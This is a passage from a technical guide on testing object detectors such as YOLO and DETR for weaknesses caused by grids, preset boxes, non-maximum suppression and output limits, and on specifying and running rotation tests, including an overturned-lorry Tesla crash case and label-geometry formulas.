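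Both of their tests are quick to repeat. On a 640 by 640 image, placing an object at every eighth pixel in each direction takes about 6,400 images. In *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection*, Bernotas (2026) measured 3.45 milliseconds per image for YOLOv8s, a small YOLO model, on one computer. At that speed, processing all the images takes about 22 seconds, so the test can be repeated with several objects and backgrounds.

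### Grid cells, preset boxes and box sizes

The original YOLO can output at most 98 boxes per image, but its limit for each grid cell matters more in practice. Its 7 × 7 grid divides a 448-pixel image into cells 64 pixels wide. Each cell outputs two boxes but only one set of class scores, and it is responsible for every object whose centre falls inside it. If three birds have their centres in the same cell, the detector must miss at least one. If a dog and a cat share a cell, it can name only one of them. Redmon and colleagues reported trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. A tester can check this limit by placing the centres of three small objects in one cell, then moving the objects into separate cells without changing their size. Recall should rise once the centres are in different cells.

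*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes how the next version replaced this scheme with preset boxes, called anchor boxes. Each cell received several anchor boxes of typical shapes, and the network predicted a class and a position for each one. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, also start from anchor boxes. During training, the program usually assigns an object to the anchor boxes that overlap it enough.

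The assumption is that new objects will have roughly the shapes of the presets. Suppose a pedestrian detector has only upright presets, one of them 40 by 80 pixels. A standing person of that size fits it perfectly. A person lying down fills a box of 80 by 40, which overlaps the preset in 1,600 of the 4,800 pixels the two boxes cover together, an IoU of 0.33. If the matching threshold is 0.5, that person gets no match. The weakness based on convolution would also be expected to cause failures on rotated objects, so such a failure doesn't by itself show which weakness is responsible. A useful control is to vary an object's proportions while keeping it upright and its area the same. Training can reduce the weakness caused by presets, because the network learns to adjust the preset boxes.

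Many current detectors have no preset box shapes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists YOLOv8 among them. These detectors still use a grid, but a much finer one. For a 640-pixel image, YOLO26 has grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 positions, or 8,400 in total, and each position outputs one box. Objects now rarely crowd into one cell, but two other fixed numbers cause problems.

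One possible weakness comes from the 8-pixel spacing of the finest grid. Earlier YOLO versions trained a grid position on an object only if the position lay inside the object's box. Grid positions lie at 4, 12, 20 pixels and so on, so a box that runs from 5 to 11 contains none. A randomly placed 6-pixel square has a (6/8)², or 56%, chance of containing a grid position, and a 4-pixel square has a 25% chance. Objects that contain no grid position don't help the detector learn to find its targets. YOLO26 avoids this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it selects positions, while still training on the true box. Testers can check for this weakness by measuring recall on objects from 4 to 12 pixels wide. With the earlier versions, recall should fall steeply below 8 pixels.

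The other number limits the size of a box. From YOLOv8 to YOLO11, the network predicted the distance from a grid position to each side of the box as a value between 0 and 15, multiplied by the grid spacing. With the coarsest spacing of 32 pixels, each side can be at most 480 pixels away, so no box can be wider than 960 pixels. If a lorry fills the full width of a 1,280-pixel image, the best possible IoU is 960/1,280, or 0.75, so the detection passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.8. Tests at 640 pixels cannot reveal the problem because the limit is wider than the image. Jocher and colleagues removed the limit in YOLO26 and used 1,280-pixel images to show the difference.

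### Non-maximum suppression

Several grid positions near an object usually output a box for it. Many detectors delete the duplicates with a procedure called non-maximum suppression:

1. Sort the boxes by confidence.
2. Keep the box with the highest confidence.
3. Delete every other box whose IoU with it is at or above a threshold. Programs usually compare only boxes of the same class.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the boxes that remain.

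The procedure treats two boxes with a large overlap as detections of the same object. This is wrong when two people stand close together or one stands partly behind the other. Suppose two people each fill a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the boxes are offset horizontally by 30 pixels. The boxes share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, so their IoU is 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure deletes one of the two correct detections.

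For two boxes of equal size, with width w and a horizontal offset d, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). At a threshold t, the procedure deletes one of them when

d ≤ w(1 − t)/(1 + t).

For boxes 100 pixels wide, that offset is 33 pixels at a threshold of 0.5 and 18 pixels at 0.7. If a test uses a threshold of 0.5 and moves two people towards each other in steps of a few pixels, one detection should disappear when the offset falls to a third of the box width. No training can make the detector output both accurate boxes below that distance. Both people can still count as found if at least one box is inaccurate enough to bring the overlap below the threshold.

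*NMS by Representative Region* (2020) estimates how often this happens in crowds, using an imaginary detector that outputs a perfect box with full confidence for each of the 99,481 people in the validation images of CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs. Suppression alone removed nearly 10% of these boxes.

*Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) shows that raising the threshold finds more pedestrians in crowded footage but also leaves more false detections with high confidence. *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2020) instead lets the detector make several predictions from each candidate region, which raised recall on crowded people from 54.4% to 63.3%.

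Suppression can also affect rotation tests. Suppose two rowing boats are moored side by side, each 300 pixels long and 50 wide, with their centres 55 pixels apart. When they lie horizontally in the image, their boxes don't overlap. When the image is rotated by 45 degrees, the upright box around each boat becomes a square with sides of about 247 pixels. The IoU of the two squares is 0.55, so suppression with a threshold of 0.5 removes one of the boxes even if the network recognised both boats. A tester who measures recall on rotated objects should use images with well-separated objects or inspect the boxes before suppression.

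Several current detectors no longer have this step:

| Detector | Non-maximum suppression |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, YOLOv8, YOLOv12, YOLOv13 | Yes |
| YOLOv10 | No |
| RT-DETR, D-FINE, DEIM, RF-DETR | No |
| YOLO26, default output | No |
| YOLO26, optional output | Yes |

The entries for YOLOv13 come from *YOLO26* (2025), an early overview of that newer model, and the rest come from Bernotas and from Jocher and colleagues. Detectors without suppression learn to output one box per object. They can still miss one of two people standing close together, but there is no reason to expect detections to drop suddenly when the two boxes are offset by a third of their width, so these detectors don't need the test at that boundary.

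For YOLO26, whether to test suppression also depends on the file that the system runs. Developers often convert a trained network to another format for a particular chip or phone. Some formats lack an operation that the default output needs, so the conversion program automatically switches to the output that requires suppression. A tester who examined only the original model would then wrongly omit the test.

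### A fixed number of detections

DETR, a detector introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), avoids suppression by using a fixed set of output slots. It has 100 learned vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from the whole image and outputs either one box with a class or "no object", so DETR cannot report more than 100 objects.

To test this limit, the paper's researchers repeated one square picture of an object on a 10 × 10 grid, then covered randomly chosen cells to vary the number of visible copies without changing their size. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different cells covered. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but missed more and more beyond that. With all 100 visible, it found only 30 on average.

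The failure began well below the hard limit, so there is a tendency here as well. The paper attributes the failure to how far such images are from anything in the training set, and acknowledges that the test cannot separate the effect of their strange appearance from that of the unusual number of objects. But images with 50 copies also look strange, and DETR handled those without error, which suggests that the number matters. Photographs of real crowds or full car parks would help separate the two effects. The test should increase the number of objects gradually, because an image with 101 objects would reveal only the limit the tester already knew.

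Adding queries raises the limit. *What Are Expected Queries in End-to-End Object Detection?* (2022) reports that simply increasing their number can raise recall but produces many near-identical queries, which makes training harder.

YOLO26 has a similar maximum, since it outputs at most 300 detections by default. If an aerial photograph shows 400 parked cars, recall cannot exceed 75%, and any false detections among the 300 lower this maximum further. Images from a car's camera are unlikely to contain 300 objects, but images from a drone might.

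### Repeated patterns in depth estimation

The same questions apply to systems that do not detect objects. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The system looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far its position shifts between them. The shift is larger for nearer objects. The method assumes that each small patch looks different from its neighbours. On regular stripes, several patches match equally well, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance.

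*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 news release from the University of Florida, reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, a repeated pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, enough to trigger a response such as braking. Attackers could exploit the weakness, but ordinary objects such as striped fences can also cause errors.

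Conventional algorithms and neural networks both failed, which supports the view that the cause lies more in the method of measurement than in the training data. Rampazzi's team therefore modified the algorithms and the models to respond differently to repeated patterns, instead of only adding examples to the training set. A tester can easily work out that repeated patterns trigger the errors, and can check this by photographing regular patterns at known distances and comparing the errors with those on irregular patterns.

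### Ranking the candidates

Going through a typical detector, with depth estimation added, gives a list like this:

| Component | Prediction | Hard limit or tendency | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Misses objects that become very small | Hard limit where the detail is lost | Same object at decreasing sizes |
| Convolution | Misses rotated objects | Tendency | Upright and rotated versions of the same object |
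| Downsampling | Confidence changes with small shifts | Tendency | Slide a crop by 0 to 32 pixels |
| Zero padding | Misses small objects in certain places | Tendency | All-zero image, then one object at every position |
| Coarse grid cells | Misses the third object in a cell | Hard limit | Three objects in one cell, then in separate cells |
| Preset boxes | Misses objects of unusual shape | Tendency | Vary the proportions at constant area |
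| Fine grid in earlier YOLO versions | Misses objects under 8 pixels | Tendency | Objects from 4 to 12 pixels wide |
| Maximum box size | Boxes too small for very large objects | Hard limit | Objects over 960 pixels wide |
| Non-maximum suppression | Loses one of two overlapping objects | Hard limit | Move two people together past a third of their width |
| Fixed number of outputs | Recall falls as objects become numerous | Hard limit at the maximum, tendency below it | Increase the number of objects gradually |
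| Matching between two cameras | Wrong distance on repeated patterns | Tendency | Regular patterns at known distances |

Few projects have time to test everything on such a list, so testers can first cross off the components that the deployed version lacks and the triggers that cannot occur in its operational design domain. They can then calculate where each hard limit lies. If normal use can exceed a limit, a few images are enough to confirm the calculation, and the developers need to change the design or restrict the detector's use.

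Rank the rest by the harm they are likely to cause. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, where exposure is how often a situation occurs. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, also consider controllability, or whether a driver can still prevent the harm. For a detector, the size of the expected drop in recall matters too, so a workable rule is

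priority = exposure × expected drop in recall × severity,

with a lower severity if another part of the system can correct the error.

Published results can give a first estimate of the drop. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that edits single objects within photographs, compares several changes across five detectors. Rotating an object reduced the number of predictions per image by 30.2%, compared with 9.3% for moving it. If both changes were equally common and dangerous, rotation would come first.

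A weakness's priority can be estimated by multiplying how often the condition occurs, how much it lowers recall, and how severe a miss is. Take a detector in a self-driving car, with invented numbers. Suppose one object in 10,000 is an overturned vehicle, recall on these is 80 percentage points lower, and a miss has a severity of 100. The priority is 0.0001 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.008. Small shifts affect every object in every frame, but suppose they lower recall by only 3 points, and a miss has a severity of 0.1 because the next frame usually corrects it. Their priority is 1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, so the overturned vehicles come first even though they are rare.

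The same detector's weaknesses can rank differently when it is used for another job. When suppression deletes the box around one of two people standing together, a car can still brake for the remaining box, so the severity is low. The same error is more severe in a system that counts passengers on a railway platform, because each deleted box lowers the count by one.

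## Deciding which rotations to test and what the right answer is

To test a detector's sensitivity to rotation, a tester needs a requirement that the detector can meet or fail. The requirement has to specify what rotates and through which angles, what the detector should output, and how much error is acceptable.

### Three kinds of rotation

When a camera tilts sideways, the whole picture turns, including the road and the horizon. When an object turns in the image plane, its surroundings stay upright. When an object turns in three dimensions, other sides of it come into view. The operational design domain determines which of these rotations can happen and at what angles.

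A camera on a car tilts only a little. Suppose a motorway's banked curves slope by up to 7%, which tilts the car by arctan 0.07, or 4 degrees. The suspension and errors in mounting the camera might add 4 more, so the range is 8 degrees in either direction. Other vehicles on the same slope tilt with the camera and still look upright, while pedestrians and lamp posts look tilted. A motorcycle leans much further. In a curve of radius r at speed v, it has to lean by about arctan(v²/gr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h and a radius of 30 metres, that is 33 degrees.

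An object turns in the image plane when it rotates about the camera's line of sight. A car on its side, seen from directly behind, still shows its rear, turned by 90 degrees. Vehicles usually come to rest on a flat surface, so angles near 90, 180 and 270 degrees matter most. Angles in between occur when a vehicle leans against a barrier or is still rolling.

If the car on its side lies across the road instead, the camera sees its roof or underside. This is out-of-plane rotation. A tester can describe such views by the vehicle's resting position and its heading. Three resting positions (left side, right side and roof) and 12 headings 30 degrees apart give 36 views of each vehicle.

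The ranges are different for other uses:

| Use | Camera tilt | Object turns in the image plane | Object turns in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway car | Up to 8° either way | Overturned vehicles seen from the front or rear, mostly near 90°, 180° and 270° | Overturned vehicles at any heading |
| Drone looking straight down | Any angle, as the drone turns | Any angle, as vehicles change heading | Overturned vehicles show a side or the underside |
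| Fixed camera above a conveyor belt | None | Any angle | Every position in which an item can rest |
| Hand-held phone | Any angle, often a quarter turn | Fallen or hanging objects | Any side the user photographs |

A requirement should cover the angles that matter in use, even if the architecture predicts worse results at other angles. For vehicles, the argument from convolution predicted the lowest recall near 135 and 225 degrees. Vehicles seldom rest at those angles, so a failure there may matter less than a smaller drop in recall at 90 degrees. Testing at 135 and 225 degrees is still a good way to check the argument.

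Developers can also narrow the domain. For example, the developers of SMIRK, a demonstration emergency-braking system, limited its domain to upright pedestrians. But a motorway system will encounter overturned vehicles even if its specification doesn't include them.

### The overturned lorry in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla drove into an overturned delivery lorry on National Highway 1 in Taiwan. The car's driver told police that he had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 110 km/h and had expected it to stop for obstacles, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). The lorry lay on its side with its roof facing the oncoming traffic, as Electrek's *Video of Tesla Model 3 crashing into a truck on Autopilot* describes, so its rotation was out-of-plane.

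Traffic cameras recorded the lorry's position and the car's failure to slow down until the last moment. The reports did not establish the following:

- **Whether Autopilot was fully on.** The evidence was the driver's statement. Electrek quoted a local report that an "auxiliary system" was on but the self-driving mode was not.
- **Who braked.** The driver said that he did, but Electrek considered automatic braking possible too.
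- **Whether the detector missed the lorry.** One Tesla owner blamed the lorry's odd shape, and others suggested its white paint or the sun. An expert quoted in the Taiwanese press said that the automatic brakes did not stop the car for stationary objects. If so, the detector might have recognised the lorry and the car would still have hit it.

Police were still investigating the cause when Taiwan News published its report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the crash, but its entry consists of similar press articles.

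A test could separate these explanations by comparing the overturned lorry with an upright one, also white and stationary, in the same place and light. If the detector misses only the overturned lorry, the lorry's unusual appearance is the likely reason. If the detector finds both but the car brakes for neither, the problem lies in a later part of the system.

A fatal crash in Fontana, California, in May 2021 also involved a Tesla on Autopilot and an overturned lorry, but happened at night. In a Wall Street Journal video, available on VoiceTube, an expert who had analysed the footage said that the system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer. Tesla said that the car had warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before the impact. Carscoops' *New Investigation Suggests Tesla And NHTSA Withheld Info Surrounding Autopilot Crashes*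 notes that the Journal did not go as far as attributing such crashes to the cameras and software. The expert's explanation of missing training data neither confirms nor rules out a contribution from the architecture.

The Taiwan crash is still useful for writing a requirement because it shows that the situation occurs and gives a realistic speed. At 110 km/h, a car covers 30.6 metres per second. Braking hard at 8 m/s², it stops in 58 metres, and a half-second delay adds 15. The detector should therefore find the vehicle from about 75 metres away. According to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (2020), the car's tyres began to smoke where the lorry's driver was standing, only 25 to 30 metres from the lorry.

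The distance also determines how small the test objects have to be in the image. An object of height H at distance D is about fH/D pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,200, a 1.4-metre-tall car lying on its roof is about 22 pixels tall at 75 metres.

### Setting the range by human performance

An attentive driver could be expected to see a lorry lying across a motorway in daylight. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and observed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. Human performance is therefore a natural minimum for a system that takes over part of the driver's job.

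Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed a form of requirement based on this idea. It has three parts:

1. an exactly defined transformation of the input;
2. the range of its parameters, set by what people can tolerate;
3. for each output, whether it should be invariant or equivariant.

The set of detected objects counts as an output, along with the class and the box. It should stay the same when an object moves, with no new misses or false detections. Hu and colleagues named limited rotation as a suitable transformation but did not give a range of angles.

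An experiment with people can supply the range. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained a car. Some pictures were originals and others had one of eight changes, such as frost or blur. For each type of change, they looked for the amount at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. Up to that amount, a classifier should be at least as accurate on changed pictures as on the originals.

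None of the eight changes was a rotation, and the scale used to measure visible change is designed for loss of image quality. For rotation, the angle can serve as the scale. Suppose people recognise 97% of upright vehicles and the experimenter collects 1,000 answers at each angle. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a drop is significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so the range of angles ends where human accuracy falls below about 96.1%.

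With 10,000 answers per angle, the limit would be 96.7%, and the range would probably be narrower. A larger experiment would so make the requirement easier for the detector to meet, which makes little sense. It is better to decide beforehand how large a drop in human accuracy matters, for example 5 points.

The detector's own limit needs a similar allowance. Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. A classifier passed only if its estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors was zero or less. A classifier whose true accuracy is the same on changed and original pictures would pass at most about one time in twenty. ResNet-50's estimated drop on noisy pictures was 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, giving an upper bound of 1.45, so it failed. It would have passed if the requirement had allowed a drop of 2 points.

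People can also respond correctly without recognising the object. The expert on the Fontana crash said that a person would have seen that something big was in the middle of the road. A test of a braking system can therefore reasonably accept any vehicle class, so that an overturned lorry reported as a bus counts as found. If people often fail on a view that occurs on the road, the developers need another safeguard, such as radar, because excluding the view from the camera's requirement does not remove the danger.

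### When rotation changes the correct class

A vehicle belongs to the same class at every angle, but some objects change class when rotated. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, and a left arrow turned by 180 degrees is a right arrow. For arrows, the class is equivariant, meaning it changes predictably with the rotation, so the tester can list the correct answers in advance. For example, a clockwise quarter turn changes left to straight ahead and straight ahead to right.

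Single digits should be tested over a limited range of rotations. A 6 rotated by 90 degrees is as far from an upright 6 as from an upright 9, so the range should stop well before 90 degrees, perhaps at 45. The range can be wider for a digit on a number plate, because the other characters show which way up the plate is.

The correct answer also depends on whether the camera or the sign has rotated. If the camera is upside down, a left-turn sign still means left, and the rest of the scene shows that the picture is inverted. If the sign itself has turned upside down on its post, its arrow points right although the road authority meant left. The developers have to decide what the detector should report in that case, and "damaged sign" may be the safest answer.

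Training can introduce the same mistake. The left-right flip that Ultralytics applies by default turns left arrows into right arrows without changing their labels, so developers should switch it off when training a detector to tell the two arrows apart.

### Working out the correct box

Take a rectangle of width w and height h, and turn it by an angle t about its centre. Its corners start at (±w/2, ±h/2). After the turn, the horizontal coordinate of each corner is ±(w/2)cos t ± (h/2)sin t. The largest possible value is half the width of the new upright box, and the same reasoning gives the height:

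width = w|cos t| + h|sin t|

height = w|sin t| + h|cos t|

Programs that rotate labelled images commonly apply this formula to the old box. The result is correct for an object that fills its old box, such as the flat side of a lorry trailer. Most objects leave the corners empty, so their new boxes are too large.

An ellipse shows by how much. If it fits a box of w by h before the turn, the tight box afterwards has

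width = √(w²cos²t + h²sin²t)

height = √(w²sin²t + h²cos²t).

When an elliptical object 200 pixels long and 50 high is turned by 45 degrees, rotating the old box gives a label 177 pixels square, while the tight box is 146 pixels square. Their areas are 31,250 and 21,250 pixels, and the smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the IoU is 0.68. A perfect detector, which outputs the tight box, passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75. COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, averages results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The perfect detector passes at four of them, so it scores 0.4 instead of 1.

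For long objects, the error is already large at small angles:

| Turn of the 200 by 50 ellipse | 0° | 5° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of the rotated label and the tight box | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

At 6 degrees of rotation the IoU falls below 0.75, so even a test of ordinary camera tilt can report failures caused entirely by the labels.

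At 45 degrees, the IoU simplifies to (w² + h²)/(w + h)². Its minimum is 0.5, for round objects. A ball is a useful control, but with rotated labels a perfect detector would only just pass at a threshold of 0.5, and a one-pixel error could make it fail.

### Tight labels and ellipse labels

The most reliable remedy is a segmentation mask, a label that marks every pixel belonging to the object. The program rotates the mask and draws the smallest box that contains it. Software that renders 3D models can produce exact masks, including for out-of-plane rotations. For photographs without masks, a person can draw the new boxes by hand.

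That is too slow for most training sets, which contain only upright boxes. In *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) looked for the best estimate of the new box from the old box alone. They generated random shapes that touched all four sides of the old box, rotated them and computed the tight box around each. They then searched for the shape whose tight box, after rotation, had the highest average IoU with those boxes. The search started from the full rectangle and converged on an ellipse.

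To compare the two kinds of label, they trained RetinaNet on COCO photographs turned by random angles, mostly within 15 degrees of upright. They tested it on other turned photographs, where masks supplied the correct boxes. The scores are average precision in percent:

| Training labels | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated old box | 35.20 | 28.37 | 22.34 | 18.47 |
| Ellipse | 38.21 | 36.83 | 33.59 | 29.95 |
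| Ellipse with adjusted training | 39.33 | 38.31 | 36.00 | 32.72 |

The ellipse labels are only estimates, and they are least certain near 45 degrees. With the adjustment, the training program therefore stops correcting a predicted box once the box overlaps its ellipse label well enough.

With the same architecture, changing the labels from rotated boxes to ellipses raised the score at 30 degrees by more than 11 points. A poor result after rotation augmentation is therefore weak evidence that an architecture cannot learn rotation. Loose labels can even harm detection of unrotated objects. On a set of transparent objects in bins, average precision at a threshold of 0.75 was 54.3% without rotation augmentation, 28.45% with rotated boxes and 56.76% with Kalra and colleagues' full method.

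Ellipse labels are not accurate enough for scoring a test. Their average IoU with the tight boxes of the random shapes was about 0.73, and the labels are too small for objects that fill their boxes. If the side of a trailer measures 200 by 50 pixels and is rotated by 45 degrees, the ellipse label is 146 pixels square and the correct box is 177 pixels square, so the IoU is again 0.68. Testers should use masks or redrawn boxes, at least for the test images.

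### Graded tolerances

A single IoU threshold doesn't show how close a detector came to failing. If its IoU falls from 0.92 to 0.78 when the object turns, the detector passes a threshold of 0.5 both times, even though its box has become noticeably worse.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, used grades to record such changes. They tested three detectors that find screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. The robot has to unscrew old laptops, and a misplaced box can lead to incomplete work or damage. The researchers added small patches of colour to the pictures and, when the detections were still correct, measured how much the confidence and the IoU had changed:

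| Grade | Change in confidence or IoU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | up to 0.01 | Acceptable |
| Small | over 0.01, up to 0.05 | Acceptable |
| Moderate | over 0.05, up to 0.10 | Violation |
| Large | over 0.10 | Violation |

One detector had confidence violations in 17.8% of these cases and IoU violations in 10.5%. The most stable detector had them in about 1% and 0.02%, respectively. A count of failures would have recorded all these cases as passes. Isaku and colleagues stressed that the limits depend on the job and that domain experts should set them.

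The same grades can apply to rotation if the tester computes each IoU against the correct box for that angle, but their limits need to allow for the size of the object. If the correct box is 20 by 20 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but one pixel too far to the right, the two boxes share 380 pixels and together cover 420, so the IoU is 0.90. This one-pixel error nearly reaches the limit of the moderate grade. The same error on a box 60 pixels square lowers the IoU by only 0.03.

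Confidence needs a different rule from IoU. If the system accepts every box above 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 has no effect on whether a box is accepted, but a smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.49 makes the system reject the box. It is therefore useful in a rotation test to record the remaining distance to the system's threshold as well as the size of the change.

### A complete requirement

The following requirement is for the car detector of a motorway braking system. The numbers are examples that developers would replace with their own:

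| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Daylight, dry motorway, forward camera tilted by up to 8° either way, vehicle fully visible and up to 75 metres away |
| Transformation | A stationary car, van, lorry or bus lies on its left side, right side or roof instead of standing on its wheels |
| Range | Every heading in steps of 30°, except views in which human recall is more than 5 points lower than for upright vehicles |
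| Comparison | An upright stationary vehicle of the same model and colour, with the same heading, place, distance and light |
| Correct class | Any vehicle class, for both the upright and the overturned vehicle |
| Correct box | The tight upright box around the vehicle's mask |
| Detection | Confidence above the braking system's threshold and IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Minimum recall | At least 90% on the upright vehicles |
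| Permitted drop | For each resting position, the drop in recall plus 1.645 standard errors is at most 5 points |
| Box quality | Where the detector finds both vehicles of a pair and both are at least 60 pixels tall, the IoU falls by more than 0.10 in at most 10% of pairs |

Without a minimum recall, a detector that missed upright and overturned vehicles equally often could pass. Treating the resting positions separately prevents good results for vehicles on their roofs from hiding poor results for those on their sides.

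Suppose a detector finds 93% of the upright vehicles and 90% of those on their left sides, and the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. The upper limit of the drop is 3 + 1.645 × 1.5, or 5.5 points, so the detector fails. If more pictures reduce the standard error to 1 point and the drop stays at 3, the upper limit is 4.6 points and the detector meets this part of the requirement.

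## Tests that rotate the whole image

The easiest way to test a detector's sensitivity to rotation is to rotate labelled photographs by known angles and run the detector on each copy. The tester also rotates the segmentation masks, draws a tight box around each one, and compares recall at every angle with recall on the upright photographs. The test needs no new photographs or 3D models. With 5,000 photographs and 24 angles, the detector processes 120,000 images, which takes about seven minutes at the speed Bernotas measured for YOLOv8s.

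Rotating a digital photograph also blurs fine detail, cuts off the corners and often changes the size of the objects. Any of these can lower recall, so the test needs controls that separate their effects from the effect of rotation.

### Choosing the angles

Steps of 15 degrees suit a full circle because they include the quarter turns and also 135 and 225 degrees, where we expect the lowest recall based on the argument from convolution. Steps of 20 degrees miss 90, 135 and 225. For a car camera that tilts by up to 8 degrees, one-degree steps from −8 to 8 are more useful.

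Coarse steps can give a reliable average but miss failures on individual images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees either way, in steps of 2 degrees, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). A classifier's failures on a photograph often did not fall in one continuous range of angles, so it could fail at one angle and succeed on both sides of it.

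The results should list recall separately for each angle. Liao (2024) pointed out in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* that a network may work well for rotations of up to 10 degrees and fail beyond that. Its average recall over all angles is then poor, although it may be usable with a nearly level camera.

### Interpolation and compression

When programs rotate an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, they commonly estimate the new pixel values by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. If fine stripes have the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and the new pixels lie halfway between the old ones, each new pixel gets the value 0.5 and the stripes disappear. The stripes survive where new pixels lie close to old ones, so the blur is uneven.

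Turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees need no interpolation, so if recall falls at these angles, blur is not the reason. A command made for quarter turns is safer than a general rotation command, which can be off by a pixel, and that can be enough to change a detection. For example, in an image 640 pixels wide, with pixels numbered 0 to 639, the centre is at 319.5. A half turn about 320 instead sends pixel 0 to position 640, outside the frame, and shifts the rest of the picture by one pixel.

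For angles between multiples of 90 degrees, the control is to rotate the photograph by the test angle and then back. The result is upright but has been interpolated twice, so it should be at least as blurred as the rotated test image. If recall on it matches recall on the original, blur does not explain the drop in recall on the rotated image. *The Geneva Reduction and Analysis Pipeline for High-contrast Imaging of planetary Companions* (2015) describes the same check on software for astronomical images. Interpolation removed fine detail, including the noise, while rotation by three successive shears preserved the noise.

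Rotating photographs at full resolution, before the detector shrinks them, reduces the blur. Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, likewise distorted images before shrinking them when they tested five YOLO versions. On images with strong noise, YOLOv8 reached an mAP of 78.3% when the program shrank the images by averaging over areas and 29.4% when it used bilinear interpolation. A rotation test should therefore use the same shrinking method for all angles.

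JPEG files contain a further trace of the angle. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid that turns with the picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, found that networks trained to estimate how far a photograph had been turned were using this grid. One network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved the turned test images as JPEGs again, which added an upright grid over the turned one.

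Woehrer confirmed the cause with pictures of random noise, which have no right way up. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 degrees of the true angle or of an angle one, two or three quarter turns from it. The network got 12.9% right when the pictures had no grid, close to the 11.1% expected by chance, and 96.1% right when they had the grid left by strong compression.

An object detector that outputs rotated boxes could learn the same shortcut from rotated training images. The remedy is to save each test image as a JPEG once after rotating it, and to save the upright images as JPEGs once too.

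### The empty corners

If the frame stays the same size, programs usually fill the empty corners with black, which creates long straight edges that ordinary photographs rarely contain. Other treatments have different side effects, which are easiest to compare for a square photograph turned by 45 degrees:

| Treatment | Effect on the picture | Effect on the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Same frame, black corners | 17% of the picture lost, 17% of the frame black | Some leave the frame |
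| Larger canvas | Nothing lost, half of the canvas black | 29% smaller after resizing to the original width |
| Crop to the largest rectangle without filler | Half of the picture lost, no filler | Some lost, the rest 41% larger after resizing |
| Circular mask at every angle, including 0° | 21% of the picture hidden at every angle | Same size, and the same ones visible at every angle |

The circular mask is the simplest to interpret because the same part of the scene stays visible at every angle. The tester scores only objects that lie entirely inside the circle. If the rotated image has black corners, the tester draws the same black triangles on the upright photograph as a control. Any drop in recall on that image comes from the triangles and the content they hide.

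Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the lost corners caused their classifiers' errors. They trained a classifier on photographs placed on a black canvas large enough to keep the whole image in view when rotated. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, it was right at all 31 angles for only 23.8% of the images, compared with 45.0% for the classifier with the ordinary frame. Lost content was therefore not the main cause. In tests on much smaller images, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports similar results with the larger canvas and the ordinary frame.

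The kind of filler also matters. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a classifier with black filler and tested it with a mirror image of the nearby picture, or the reverse, accuracy dropped significantly. They also trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs with random turns and shifts. It was right on 69.3% of randomly turned test photographs but only 66.0% of untouched ones, probably because it had adapted to blur and black corners. Upright images therefore need the same treatment as turned ones, or the comparison would make it look as if tilting the camera improves accuracy.

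### Object size and position

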